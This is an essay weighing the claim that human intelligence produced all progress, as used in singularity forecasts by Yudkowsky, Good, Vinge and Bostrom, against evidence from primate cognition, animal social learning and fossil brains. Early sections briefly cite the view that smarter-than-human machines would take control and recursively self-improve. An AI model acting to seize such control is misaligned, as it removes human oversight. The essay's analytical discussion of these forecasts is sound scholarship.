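# Human intelligence as the source of social and technological progress

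## What is claimed, and what would make it true?

Many writers on long-run history treat human intelligence as the source of social and technological progress. On this view, human brains produced farming, writing, courts of law, vaccines and computers, and chimpanzees and crows have nothing comparable because their brains are less able. This sounds close to common sense, and since the 1960s a number of mathematicians, philosophers and writers have used it to make a forecast. They argue that if human intelligence produced everything that separates modern life from life on the savanna, then a more intelligent kind of mind would bring a change at least as large.

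"Intelligence" here means the ability to solve new problems by learning and reasoning. It refers to the ability of a single mind unless the context indicates otherwise. "Progress" means a lasting gain in what people can make, know or organise. Calling something progress does not imply approval, so the machine gun and the tax office both count. The main rival to individual intelligence as an explanation of progress is what people learn from one another. Social learning means acquiring a skill or belief from others by imitation, teaching or language. Cumulative culture is knowledge acquired this way that people have improved over generations until no one could have invented it alone.

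### The statement of 2007

The most compact version of the argument is in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI). It appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit he co-founded. Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing up three separate ideas under the word "singularity", and he gave each a "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim". In the core claim of the idea he called the Event Horizon, he wrote that humans have been the smartest beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years, and that "All our social and technological progress was produced by human brains." He then predicted that technology would soon be able to improve on human intelligence, through AI or devices that join brains to computers, and that this would create a future different in kind from the present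 and far weirder than most science fiction.

The same school's strong claim is that nobody can predict such a future at all. To predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level. Likewise, to predict what a superhuman mind would do, a person should have to be as intelligent as that mind. The core claim could be true even if this one is false. The strong claim also doesn't depend on anything in human history, so the rest of the discussion can leave it aside.

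Yudkowsky credited the Event Horizon to Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist. He listed himself, together with the British statistician I. J. Good, under a different school, the Intelligence Explosion, which starts from the sentence "Intelligence has always been the source of technology." It is easy to read the two premises as the same thought, but they differ. The Event Horizon premise names an organ. Brains reason, but they also remember, copy and obey, and a technique that spread because children imitated their elders without understanding it still came out of brains. The Intelligence Explosion premise names a capacity, and that same technique is poor evidence for it. (It is also the narrower of the two in what it tries to explain, since it leaves out social progress.)

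The second premise also has to support a stronger claim. An intelligence explosion, in Good's sense, would occur if machines able to design better machines improved at an accelerating rate. Intelligence produces technology, which in turn produces greater intelligence, in a loop. In the strong form, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers *k* others, a single improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total. For *k* = 0.5 the sum is 2 and for *k* = 0.9 it is 10, while at *k* = 1 or above it has no limit. The argument therefore depends on how much extra technology a little extra intelligence produces. Yudkowsky later made this the central question, calling it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The Event Horizon needs no loop, because one step up in intelligence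 is enough for its conclusion, provided that intelligence was what mattered in the past.

Yudkowsky's remaining school, Accelerating Change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself. Yudkowsky thought the three schools' core claims supported each other. They may do so as forecasts, but they compete to some extent as explanations of the same history, because the more of today's technology is explained by earlier technology, the less is left for intelligence to explain.

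### Forerunners

The forecast was made before anyone stated the premise. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early statements, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Turing took for granted that machines that outstripped human thought would take control.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. The hard part of building an intelligent machine should therefore be reaching the level of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to the baby would cost many times more money, but going from the baby to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage. Engineers could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and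 ask it to design a larger and more economical one. After that, science would develop explosively, meaning far faster than it ever had. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. If machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, he thought the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred men and women. He therefore expected intelligence itself to drive progress, largely regardless of whether it belonged to machines or humans.

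The better-known version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) reproduces its central passage. In that passage, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The premise about the past is in the middle step, which classes machine design as an intellectual activity. This assumes that thought is the scarce ingredient of a better machine, and that workshops, materials, trial runs and money will keep up. That may be true, but Good treats it in the passage as too obvious to argue.

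Vinge gave the idea its name and the image of a black hole. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* quotes his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, a point past which our understanding fails. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists that column as his first printed piece on the subject. "Event Horizon" seems to be Yudkowsky's label for the idea. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a later set of answers based on the same three schools, pointed out that Vinge's 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons.

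That essay comes closest to Yudkowsky's two premises in its comparison with evolution, which Vinge called the best analogy he could see. Animals adapt to problems and even make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Selection has no model of the world, so it has to test each variant in the world itself, over generations. Humans can model the world in their heads and ask "what if?", so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection. Vinge concluded that machines running the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Kevin Kelly, whom Elon University cites, similarly reports Vinge as saying that the closest analogy is the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom.

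This is a good comparison between a species that can think ahead and natural selection, which cannot, but it covers only how quickly each finds solutions and leaves out how those solutions last. Natural selection stores its solutions in genes. A person who solves a problem in an afternoon and tells nobody has done nothing for the next generation, so human thought outpaces selection over the long run only if people also have some way to keep what they find. Vinge did not think speed was enough either, and suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years of dog life would probably not produce any human insight.

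In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to capabilities of the human brain that other brains lack. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but he argues that a "modest advantage in general intelligence" led humans to language, technology and complex social organisation. The advantage compounded because each generation built on what its predecessors had achieved. Bostrom concludes that the fate of humans would depend on machines of greater intelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In his first chapter, he adds that fairly minor changes in brain size and organisation led to a great leap in cognitive ability. Good's reasoning about the baby and the lizard is similar, since it also links a small change in the brain to an enormous change in the result.

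Compounding is an important addition, though the preface gives it only one sentence. Bostrom's humans have a slightly better brain and also build on what earlier generations achieved. The argument depends on how much each contributed to the result, but the preface does not need to settle that for its own purpose. The case still opens with human intelligence. *Resources for Chapter 1* shows that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled the first chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Humanity's Special Power".

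### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, with one step that the 2007 statement leaves unspoken, the argument runs:

1. For the last hundred thousand years humans have been the most intelligent beings on Earth.
2. In that time human brains produced all social and technological progress.
3. They did so because of their intelligence, in such a way that more intelligent minds would have produced more, or something of another kind.
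4. Technology will soon produce minds more intelligent than any human.
5. Therefore those minds will bring about a change of a new order.

The conclusion does not follow from steps 1, 2 and 4 without step 3. Human hands helped make nearly every tool and building of the past hundred thousand years, and no animal has better ones, yet nobody expects a more dexterous hand to begin a new era of history. Hands were indispensable, but we have no reason to think that hands better than ours would make much difference. Brains are very plausibly different in this respect, but that claim needs evidence, and step 2 alone does not provide it.

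How broadly "intelligence" is defined also affects which steps are true. In *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky credits "one trick", intelligence, with fire, wheat, aeroplanes and the end of smallpox. He objects to equating intelligence with book-learning, since charisma also resides in the brain, and his model of intelligence is a whole human being compared with a mouse. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the online supplement to his book with Soares, uses a broader definition that includes anything that predicts events or steers them towards an outcome. By that definition, the stock market is intelligent within its narrow domain because it predicts share prices better than almost anyone can. Vinge likewise suggested that large computer networks and their users might together "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.

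A broad definition of intelligence is acceptable, but if it covers every process that finds good solutions, then "intelligence produced all progress" is nearly true by definition, and no discovery in archaeology or psychology could count against it. Such a definition also casts doubt on step 1, because human groups and markets would then have long been smarter than any human. If intelligence instead means the problem-solving ability of one mind, evidence could confirm or refute step 2. The forecast also needs this narrower sense, at least where the forecast concerns a new and smarter kind of mind.

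### A hundred thousand years in dates

Yudkowsky's period is long, and most of its events fall near the end. The earlier dates below are approximate, and archaeologists sometimes revise them.

| When | What happened | Part of the last 100,000 years already over |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 to 50,000 years ago | Main dispersal of modern humans from Africa | 40 to 50% |
| 12,000 years ago | First farming, in south-west Asia | 88% |
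| 5,300 years ago | First writing, in Mesopotamia | 95% |
| From about 1760 | Industrial production, first in Britain | 99.7% |
| 1940s | Electronic computers | 99.9% |

Economic growth was just as uneven. Bostrom reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of the world economy's doubling time: 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farming societies and 6.3 years for industrial society. At the hunter-gatherer rate, an economy would grow by less than a third in the 88,000 years before farming. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Bostrom puts little weight on that extrapolation and says his case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not depend on it.

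The dates make step 2 harder to interpret. According to step 1, humans were the smartest beings on the planet throughout the period, yet they had no farms for nearly 90% of it and no writing for about 95%. If brains were the source of progress, they produced very little of it for most of that time and then a great deal.

### Three readings of "source"

Calling brains the source of progress could mean that they were necessary for it. This is surely true, and critics of the argument can accept it, but it is nearly trivial, given that progress is a gain in what people can make, know or organise. Brains are not necessary for clever design in general. Natural selection built wings and eyes without a brain to guide it, though slowly, and Vinge's comparison depends on this.

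The claim could also mean, much more ambitiously, that human brains were sufficient for progress. Humans went 88,000 years without farming, which makes the simple version hard to defend. A defender can add conditions, such as enough time, enough people, or a mild climate with plants worth sowing. These are reasonable, but anyone who adds them concedes that progress required something besides brains.

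The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie described this situation in *Causes and Conditions* (1965), using the example of a house fire that investigators say was caused by a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough to burn the house down, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no working sprinkler. It was not strictly required either, since an overturned lamp could have started a fire there. Mackie's solution was to treat the short circuit as a necessary part of a set of conditions that was together sufficient for the fire, although other sets would have been sufficient too. Most of what we ordinarily call causes are partial causes of this kind. Able brains and wild cereals both fit the description, as necessary parts of a set of conditions that produced farming in one place and time.

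Investigators name the short circuit in their report and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. The usual explanation is that they are comparing the day of the fire with the day before, when the house also had oxygen but did not burn. Only the short circuit was new, which makes it the difference-maker, meaning the factor whose variation explains why an outcome differs between two cases.

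C. Kenneth Waters, a philosopher of biology, made the idea precise in *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007). He distinguished potential difference-makers, which would change the outcome if they varied, from actual ones, which did vary and whose variation accounts for the differences that occurred in a particular population. He drew his examples from classical genetics. Many genes and conditions affect the colour of a fruit fly's eye. If the flies in one laboratory share the same conditions and differ in only one relevant gene, that gene is the actual difference-maker for eye colour, even though it could not produce the colour by itself. The answer might change for other flies, or for flies whose food varied. An actual difference-maker is always relative to a set of cases, so a question about *the* difference-maker is incomplete unless it specifies which cases are being compared.

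A third reading of "source" is that brains were the difference-maker. The conclusion about future minds requires intelligence to be a potential difference-maker, meaning that more of it would change the outcome. But we can learn directly from the history of the past hundred thousand years only which factors varied and what followed when they did.

### A worked example

The three readings are easier to tell apart with a toy model. Suppose a society's progress over a century equals the average ability of its members times its population times the stock of knowledge it inherited.

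progress = ability × population × inherited knowledge

The equation captures the plausible idea that each factor multiplies the effect of the others, though real history does not follow any such equation. More people have more ideas, as Bostrom notes of the period after farming began, and an able person can do more with algebra than without it. If any factor is zero, progress is zero, so each factor is necessary but none is sufficient.

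Questions about what share of progress is due to ability often have no answer, because causes generally don't have separate shares when the effect of one depends on the other. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained this in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks side by side, one can count each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick.

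If progress is the product of population, ability and knowledge, the share of progress credited to ability can depend on which rose first. Suppose population stays at 1 while ability rises from 1 to 2 and knowledge rises from 1 to 10. Progress then rises from 1 to 20, a gain of 19. If ability rises first, it adds 1 and knowledge then adds 18. If knowledge rises first, it adds 9 and ability then adds 10. Ability's share of the gain is therefore either 1/19 or 10/19, even though the total is the same in both cases. Claims that human intelligence deserves most of the credit for civilisation, or only a little of it, face the same problem.

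The comparative question is better posed. The three rows below represent a community of chimpanzees, a band of people 50,000 years ago and a present-day society. The numbers are invented to be easy to follow, and population stays at 1 so that only two factors vary.

| | Ability | Population | Inherited knowledge | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| People 50,000 years ago | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
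| People now | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

Progress differs a hundredfold between the chimpanzees and the early people, and ability accounts for all of the difference. Between the early people and the modern ones, progress differs a thousandfold, and knowledge accounts for all of it because ability did not change. Ability is still necessary, since progress in the last row would be zero if ability were zero. People can therefore read the table correctly and still disagree about whether intelligence is the source of progress, depending on whether they compare species or centuries.

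A defender of the argument has a good reply, which is that earlier people worked out the knowledge we inherit. If each century's progress adds to the stock of knowledge for the next, the stock grows at a rate set by ability times population, and with both of those constant it grows exponentially. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow in the same way. Suppose one pound grows to a thousand over a long period. The interest rate is constant, so it cannot explain the difference between the first year and the last. But it explains nearly all the difference between accounts, since over the same period one pound would grow to only about 32 pounds at half the rate and to a million at double the rate. This is roughly Bostrom's point about compounding. Ability could be constant, and so explain none of the change from one century to the next, yet still matter enormously to where a species ends up.

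The reply is sound but limited, and it shows where evidence for step 3 would have to come from. If ability stayed level throughout a record, we can't learn from that record how a different level of ability would have affected progress, however long the record or great the progress. We need cases in which ability differed, between species, between earlier and later members of the human line, or between people alive at the same time. Even then, the toy model favors the argument, because it multiplies the factors together, so doubling ability doubles progress whatever the levels of the other factors. If the scarcest factor limited progress instead, extra ability might add nothing.

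The first row of the table may also credit ability with too much, because it gives chimpanzees the same inherited knowledge as the people of 50,000 years ago and so leaves ability to explain the entire gap between them. Those people had inherited fire, stone toolmaking and very probably language. If that inheritance explains a good part of the gap, ability explains less of it, unless the capacity to copy, teach and remember accurately is itself a large part of what makes a human brain more able than a chimpanzee's.

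## Why did humans, and not other animals, build technology?

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the other great apes. Chimpanzees have grasping hands, live in groups and use sticks and stones to get food, yet no chimpanzee has ever made a pot or a wheel. This contrast is the best evidence that intelligence is the source of technology, because species do differ in ability, but it doesn't show how the larger brain helps. It might make humans better at reasoning about everything, or it might mainly make them better at learning what other people already know. In the second case, a human with nobody to learn from would benefit far less from it.

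### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to determine whether humans have more general intelligence than other apes or a special talent for learning from one another. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who were still years away from school. If humans have more general intelligence, the children should have outscored the apes by a similar margin on every task. A special talent for social learning should have put them ahead on social tasks and about level on the rest.

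The battery had 16 tasks and took each participant three to five hours over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of food after it had moved, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a noise to locate hidden food. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying and failing to do. The table shows the share of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

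| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking food that changes location | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding hidden food from a noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone intended to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
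| Pointing to get hidden food | 72% | 74% | 73% |

In a study by Herrmann and colleagues, children tied with chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as well on social ones. The researchers concluded that the results did not support the idea that humans are just generally smarter.

About two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees in the social average comes from a single task, copying a demonstrated solution, which each participant tried three times. The average gives equal weight to three groups of tasks, and this is the only task in its group. Without it, the children still lead by roughly 69% to 49%, so The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* wrongly reports that they did better only in social learning.

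The tie on the physical tasks is just as fragile. The children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. They lost the fourth, reaching for food with a stick, which is close to how many wild chimpanzees get food and which each participant tried only once. Without that task, the children average 80% on cause and effect and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the pattern and allowed for another reading of their data, in which the distinctive human ability is to understand hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They suspected that this ability evolved first for dealing with minds and was later applied to objects. Even so, this reading fits much better with the view that human reasoning is special.

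The children's age also matters, because adults build technology, and human adults would outperform chimpanzees on most of the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues think that early social skills help children develop other abilities, because a child who is good at learning from others can learn counting, tool use and eventually algebra. But a child's brain also keeps maturing after the age of two and a half, and a test at one age can't separate the effects of teaching from those of maturation. Raising children without any culture would separate them, but nobody should run that experiment.

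It is also unclear how well the battery measures the abilities that matter for technology. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and got results largely comparable with those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* later reported a similar finding in birds. Either all these animals are about equally intelligent or the tests are too coarse to separate them. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, which suggests that skill at reading people is not enough to start a civilisation.

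### The ratchet

Michael Tomasello, one of the psychologists behind the battery, explains the importance of copying by comparing human culture to a ratchet, a mechanism that turns one way and does not slip back. Someone improves a technique, and others copy it closely enough that the improvement outlives its inventor. The next person to improve the technique starts from the better version. If copying is poor, the improvement disappears and the next generation has to begin again. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the general idea to 1714, when Bernard Mandeville credited human achievements more to time and collective effort than to individual genius.

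On this account, a species could have many clever inventors and still make little technological progress. In the toy model of ability, population and inherited knowledge, its inherited knowledge would never rise much above the starting value. Some researchers think apes are in this position. According to their "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, apes do not copy know-how from one another. Each species has a range of behaviours that its members can work out for themselves, and an apparent chimpanzee tradition is the same invention made repeatedly, with some help from seeing where others feed and what they handle. Researchers can test the hypothesis by finding a skill that animals fail to invent by themselves and seeing whether they can learn it from a companion.

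### What bees and chimpanzees can learn from each other

Two teams published such tests on the same day in March 2024. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, put a drop of sugar solution under the lid of a small box. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to these boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. Even bees being trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until they found an extra reward under it, which the experimenters later removed. Fifteen untrained bees then each foraged alongside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions, and five learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the first step.

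The five bees that learned had all watched demonstrators squeeze past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately learned. Squeezing more or less merges the two steps, and a bee that followed close behind a squeezing demonstrator ended up squeezing too, so the bees may have reproduced the action without imitating it in any demanding sense. Bridges and colleagues accept that one bee in a million might solve the box alone. But bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so the colonies without a demonstrator had more time to solve it than a typical bee spends foraging in its life.

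*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) tested 66 chimpanzees in two groups at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts out of a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, drop the ball into it and push it back. Each group had a machine and about 75 balls for three months, but no chimpanzee got it to work. The experimenters then taught one female in each group, which took eight sessions of about 20 minutes, and let the others watch her. Over the next two months 14 more chimpanzees learned, each after seeing at least nine successes. The task was hard even with a model to follow, and one chimpanzee watched the machine being used 406 times without ever managing it.

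From the order in which the chimpanzees learned, van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated that social transmission accounted for between 18.5% and 100% of the learning. This is good evidence that social transmission played a part, but the range is too wide to show how large that part was. They leave open whether the animals copied the sequence of actions or only learned which objects and places mattered, a distinction that is important to defenders of the latent-solutions idea. Another team's paper, *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, provides contrary evidence from four chimpanzees that were given six different kinds of opportunity to learn stone toolmaking from humans.

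If the bee result holds up, an animal does not need a large brain to learn something it could not have invented, so this ability alone cannot set humans apart. Bumblebees also illustrate how knowledge can fail to accumulate for reasons unrelated to intelligence. In temperate climates a colony usually dies within the year, and the young queens that survive have had little chance to learn from experienced foragers, so a technique discovered in summer would be lost by spring.

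Both experiments are limited because humans supplied the invention, designing the boxes and training the first demonstrators with extra rewards or hints. The experiments therefore tested whether animals can keep a skill that no member of the group could have produced. A working ratchet also requires the group to keep producing its own improvements, and neither experiment tested whether animals do this.

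In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues combined genetic traces of past migration with records of how wild chimpanzees in different places get food. They covered 35 study sites, according to the University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*, and sorted the behaviour into foraging without tools, with simple tools and with toolsets, which are several tools used in sequence. In the Congo region, for example, chimpanzees dig down to an underground termite nest with a strong stick, then fish for the termites with a plant stem whose end they have frayed into a brush.

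Chimpanzee toolsets had the strongest links across populations that are now far apart. This would be expected if chimpanzees rarely invent toolsets and females, who move to new communities when they mature, bring them along. If chimpanzees reinvented everything locally, migration should make little difference to who uses which tools. Where some sites had a toolset and others had only its simpler components, genetic evidence again indicated past migration between them, which suggests that the complex version developed from the simple one.

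The evidence is indirect, because stick tools rot, nobody observed a toolset spreading, and populations with common ancestors may resemble one another in other ways. Still, the evidence makes it harder to believe that individual chimpanzees develop their technology entirely on their own. It also suggests that something other than intelligence may explain why chimpanzees have so little cumulative culture. Gunasekaram and colleagues propose that limited contact between groups allowed only a few cases of cumulative culture to develop, and that early humans began to move between groups more often and so came to depend on what they exchanged.

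### From cumulative to open-ended

Findings like these have led some researchers to revise their view of what separates humans from other animals. *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures and with other ways in which parents influence offspring, including chemical marks on genes. It concludes that neither cumulative change nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), an account from Morgan's university, gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. On the revised view, humans are unique in that the process has no visible end. According to The Conversation, animal cultures affect only a few behaviours, such as courtship and feeding, while human culture affects a growing range,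 from clothing to storytelling.

The proposal has precedents. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (Borg, Buskell and colleagues, 2022) had already argued that only human culture is open-ended, meaning it can produce a continuous stream of new traits with no limit set in advance. The paper also distinguished traditions that grow "tall", as improvements pile up on one technique, from repertoires that grow wide. For example, a species could refine its termite fishing for a very long time without finding another use for a stick.

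This describes the difference better but doesn't explain it, because several causes would each produce the same pattern. Chimpanzee culture may stay narrow because chimpanzees can't think of new uses for what they know, because too few of them exchange ideas, or because they have no language for raising a problem they aren't facing at that moment.

Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, used a computer model to ask what conditions open-ended growth needs. They represent a society's technology as a string of ones and zeros, and its needs, problems and goals as another string. The better the two strings match, the better the technology solves the problems. A longer string stands for greater complexity. In each generation the society earns resources according to the formula

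resources = *P* × *E* − *T* × (1 − *E*)

where *P* is the length of the problem string, *T* the length of the technology string and *E* the match between them, from 0 to 1. If both strings have ten digits and the match is 0.8, the society earns 8 − 2 = 6. With a hundred digits and the same match it earns 60. If the match falls to 0.5, it earns nothing at either length. Taking on more problems therefore pays, but only if technology keeps up.

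The society spends its resources trying random changes to either string, each of which deletes, flips or adds one digit. It always accepts a change that improves the match. Two settings, one for technology and one for problems, determine how often it accepts other changes. Winters and Charbonneau started each society with strings of two digits and ran every combination of settings a thousand times. In the vast majority of cases, the society ran out of resources and stopped developing. Endless growth was rare and required enough selection to keep the technology working and enough random change to keep the society from settling into a fixed state, with problems and technology each shaping the other.

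The model adds a reason why good copying might not be enough. A society that perfected its answers to a fixed set of problems would have nothing left to improve. A chimpanzee community that copied flawlessly might reach this point once it had perfected skills such as termite fishing. The model can't show how much intelligence matters, since it contains no individuals. An intelligent mind might propose changes that are better than random, or notice problems others had missed, and either would probably help. But the proposed changes in the model are random, and open-ended growth still sometimes occurs.

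### Reasoning first or learning first?

The psychologist Steven Pinker is a leading defender of the view that reasoning comes first. He argues that humans occupy a "cognitive niche": they form mental models of how plants, animals and objects work, and use them to devise traps, poisons and tools within a single lifetime, while their prey can evolve defences only over many generations. Vinge makes a similar comparison between human thought and natural selection. Pinker includes language and cooperation in the niche because they let people share what they have worked out, but on this view the main thing worth sharing is an understanding of cause and effect. Supporters contrast the "improvisational intelligence" of humans, which can deal with unfamiliar environments, with the "dedicated intelligence" of other animals, which suits each of them to a particular way of life.

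Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study cultural evolution, argue that humans occupy a "cultural niche", meaning that they depend on learning from others. The three accept that humans are unusually good at reasoning, but deny that any individual could work out everything a person needs to know to live in the Arctic or the Kalahari. In their account, people manage by copying those who are doing well. Small improvements and lucky accidents build up over generations, so a technique can become very good even though no one along the way fully understood why it worked.

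Both sides think technology required both intelligence and learning from others, but they disagree about what would happen if one were missing. If Pinker is right, clever people who arrived in a strange place without local knowledge should do fairly well, because they could reason their way to what they needed. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich would expect them to do badly. The comparison with apes can't settle the disagreement, because children outperform apes both at copying, which seems to support the cultural niche, and at working out hidden causes, which seems to support the cognitive niche.

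### Brains and culture as a loop

Reasoning and culture may also have driven each other's growth. Once a group has useful skills, individuals who learn well have an advantage, so natural selection favours brains that are better at learning. Those brains can hold and improve more skills, which makes learning well even more advantageous. Borg and colleagues give the example of cooking, a cultural practice that may have made larger brains and smaller guts and jaws possible. They add that making and using tools selected for attention, working memory, language and tolerance of others, all of which in turn helped culture grow.

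Orangutans provide some evidence that learning from others can make a species more intelligent. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared the two in zoos, where conditions were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that chances to learn socially favoured better brains in general, though a comparison of only two species can't rule out other differences between them.

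A loop like this makes it very hard to give either side the credit. Suppose that brains and culture both start at a level of 1, and that in each period each of them grows by a tenth of the other's level. (The numbers are again invented.)

new brains = brains + 0.1 × culture

new culture = culture + 0.1 × brains

After 50 periods, brains and culture both reach about 117. If culture has no effect on brains, brains stay at 1 and culture reaches only 6, which is about 95% lower. If brains have no effect on culture, culture stays at 1, about 99% lower. By this test, each effect is responsible for nearly all of culture's final level, but the two percentages can't be shares of that level because they add up to more than 100%.

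Gains in the loop also compound, so a fairly small initial difference between two species could have grown into the enormous gap between humans and chimpanzees. That difference could have been Bostrom's "modest advantage in general intelligence" or anything else that sped up the loop, such as a longer childhood, greater tolerance of strangers or more movement between groups. We can't tell which it was from the size of the final gap.

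Fossils might show whether larger brains or the crucial social skills came first. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that these skills had not yet evolved in *Homo erectus*, a member of the human lineage that lived one to two million years ago. The brains of its young grew more like those of young chimpanzees, and its groups show few signs of elaborate cultural differences. Yet *Homo erectus* already had a much larger brain than any chimpanzee. If Herrmann and colleagues are right, much of the growth in brain size came before the kind of learning that now seems most distinctively human.

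## Did human brains change when progress began?

If a better brain set off human progress, the brain should have changed at about the time that invention sped up. That happened several times: when stone tools became hard to make, when beads and cave paintings appeared, when people began to farm and when they built factories. A match in timing wouldn't prove that the brain changed first, since brains and culture may have driven each other, but a mismatch would be more informative because an unchanged brain can't explain why society changed.

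### Size first, then shape

Brains don't fossilise, so researchers study endocasts, which are casts of the inside of the skull. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, used CT scans to measure the endocasts of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils. The oldest, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) gives their braincase volume as around 1,400 millilitres, which is within the range of people alive today, so our species has had a modern-sized brain from the start.

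Brain shape took longer than brain size to become modern. The Jebel Irhoud endocasts are long and low, like those of Neanderthals. Ours are rounder, bulging at the parietal lobes, near the upper back of the head, and at the cerebellum below them. Endocasts get rounder in younger fossils, and only those less than 35,000 years old fully match living people. Neubauer and colleagues estimate that the modern shape emerged between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, and note that signs of modern behaviour built up in the archaeological record over the same period.

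That window is wide partly because fossils are missing. Bower reports in *Human brains rounded into shape over 200,000 years or more* that four of the skulls are 120,000 to 115,000 years old and 13 are between about 36,000 and 8,000 years old. The remaining three are older. The sample has nothing from the nearly 80,000 years in which most of the interesting change is supposed to have happened, so we can't match the change to any particular invention.

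It is also unclear what a rounder brain can do that a longer one can't. The parietal lobes help with planning and tool use, and the cerebellum with movement and language, but Neubauer warns in *The evolution of modern human brain organization* (Springer Nature Communities) that these functions did not necessarily change when the shape did. He thinks shape matters because babies' braincases become round within a few months around birth, while the brain's wiring is forming, so a change in adult shape may be a trace of a change in early development. Fisher and Gunz (2018) explain in *Frequently asked questions* that the shape also evolved independently of volume. With other colleagues, they found that certain Neanderthal gene fragments make the brains of living people slightly less round. The effect was so small that detecting it took scans of thousands of people, and it doesn't show whether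 rounder brains work better.

Perhaps the brain didn't change. The shape of a braincase also depends on the face and skull base, which keep growing until adulthood, whereas the brain nearly stops growing at five or six. If early people had different brains, their children's braincases should already differ from ours, but if only their faces were different, the difference should appear only in adults. To test this, Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, compared living people with fossils from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, and from Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel, 120,000 to 100,000 years old. The fossil children did not differ significantly from living children (*P* = 0.36), but the fossil adults did differ from living adults (*P* = 0.002). Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that the human brain was much as it is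 now by 160,000 years ago, and that differences in chewing or breathing may explain the remaining difference in adult braincases.

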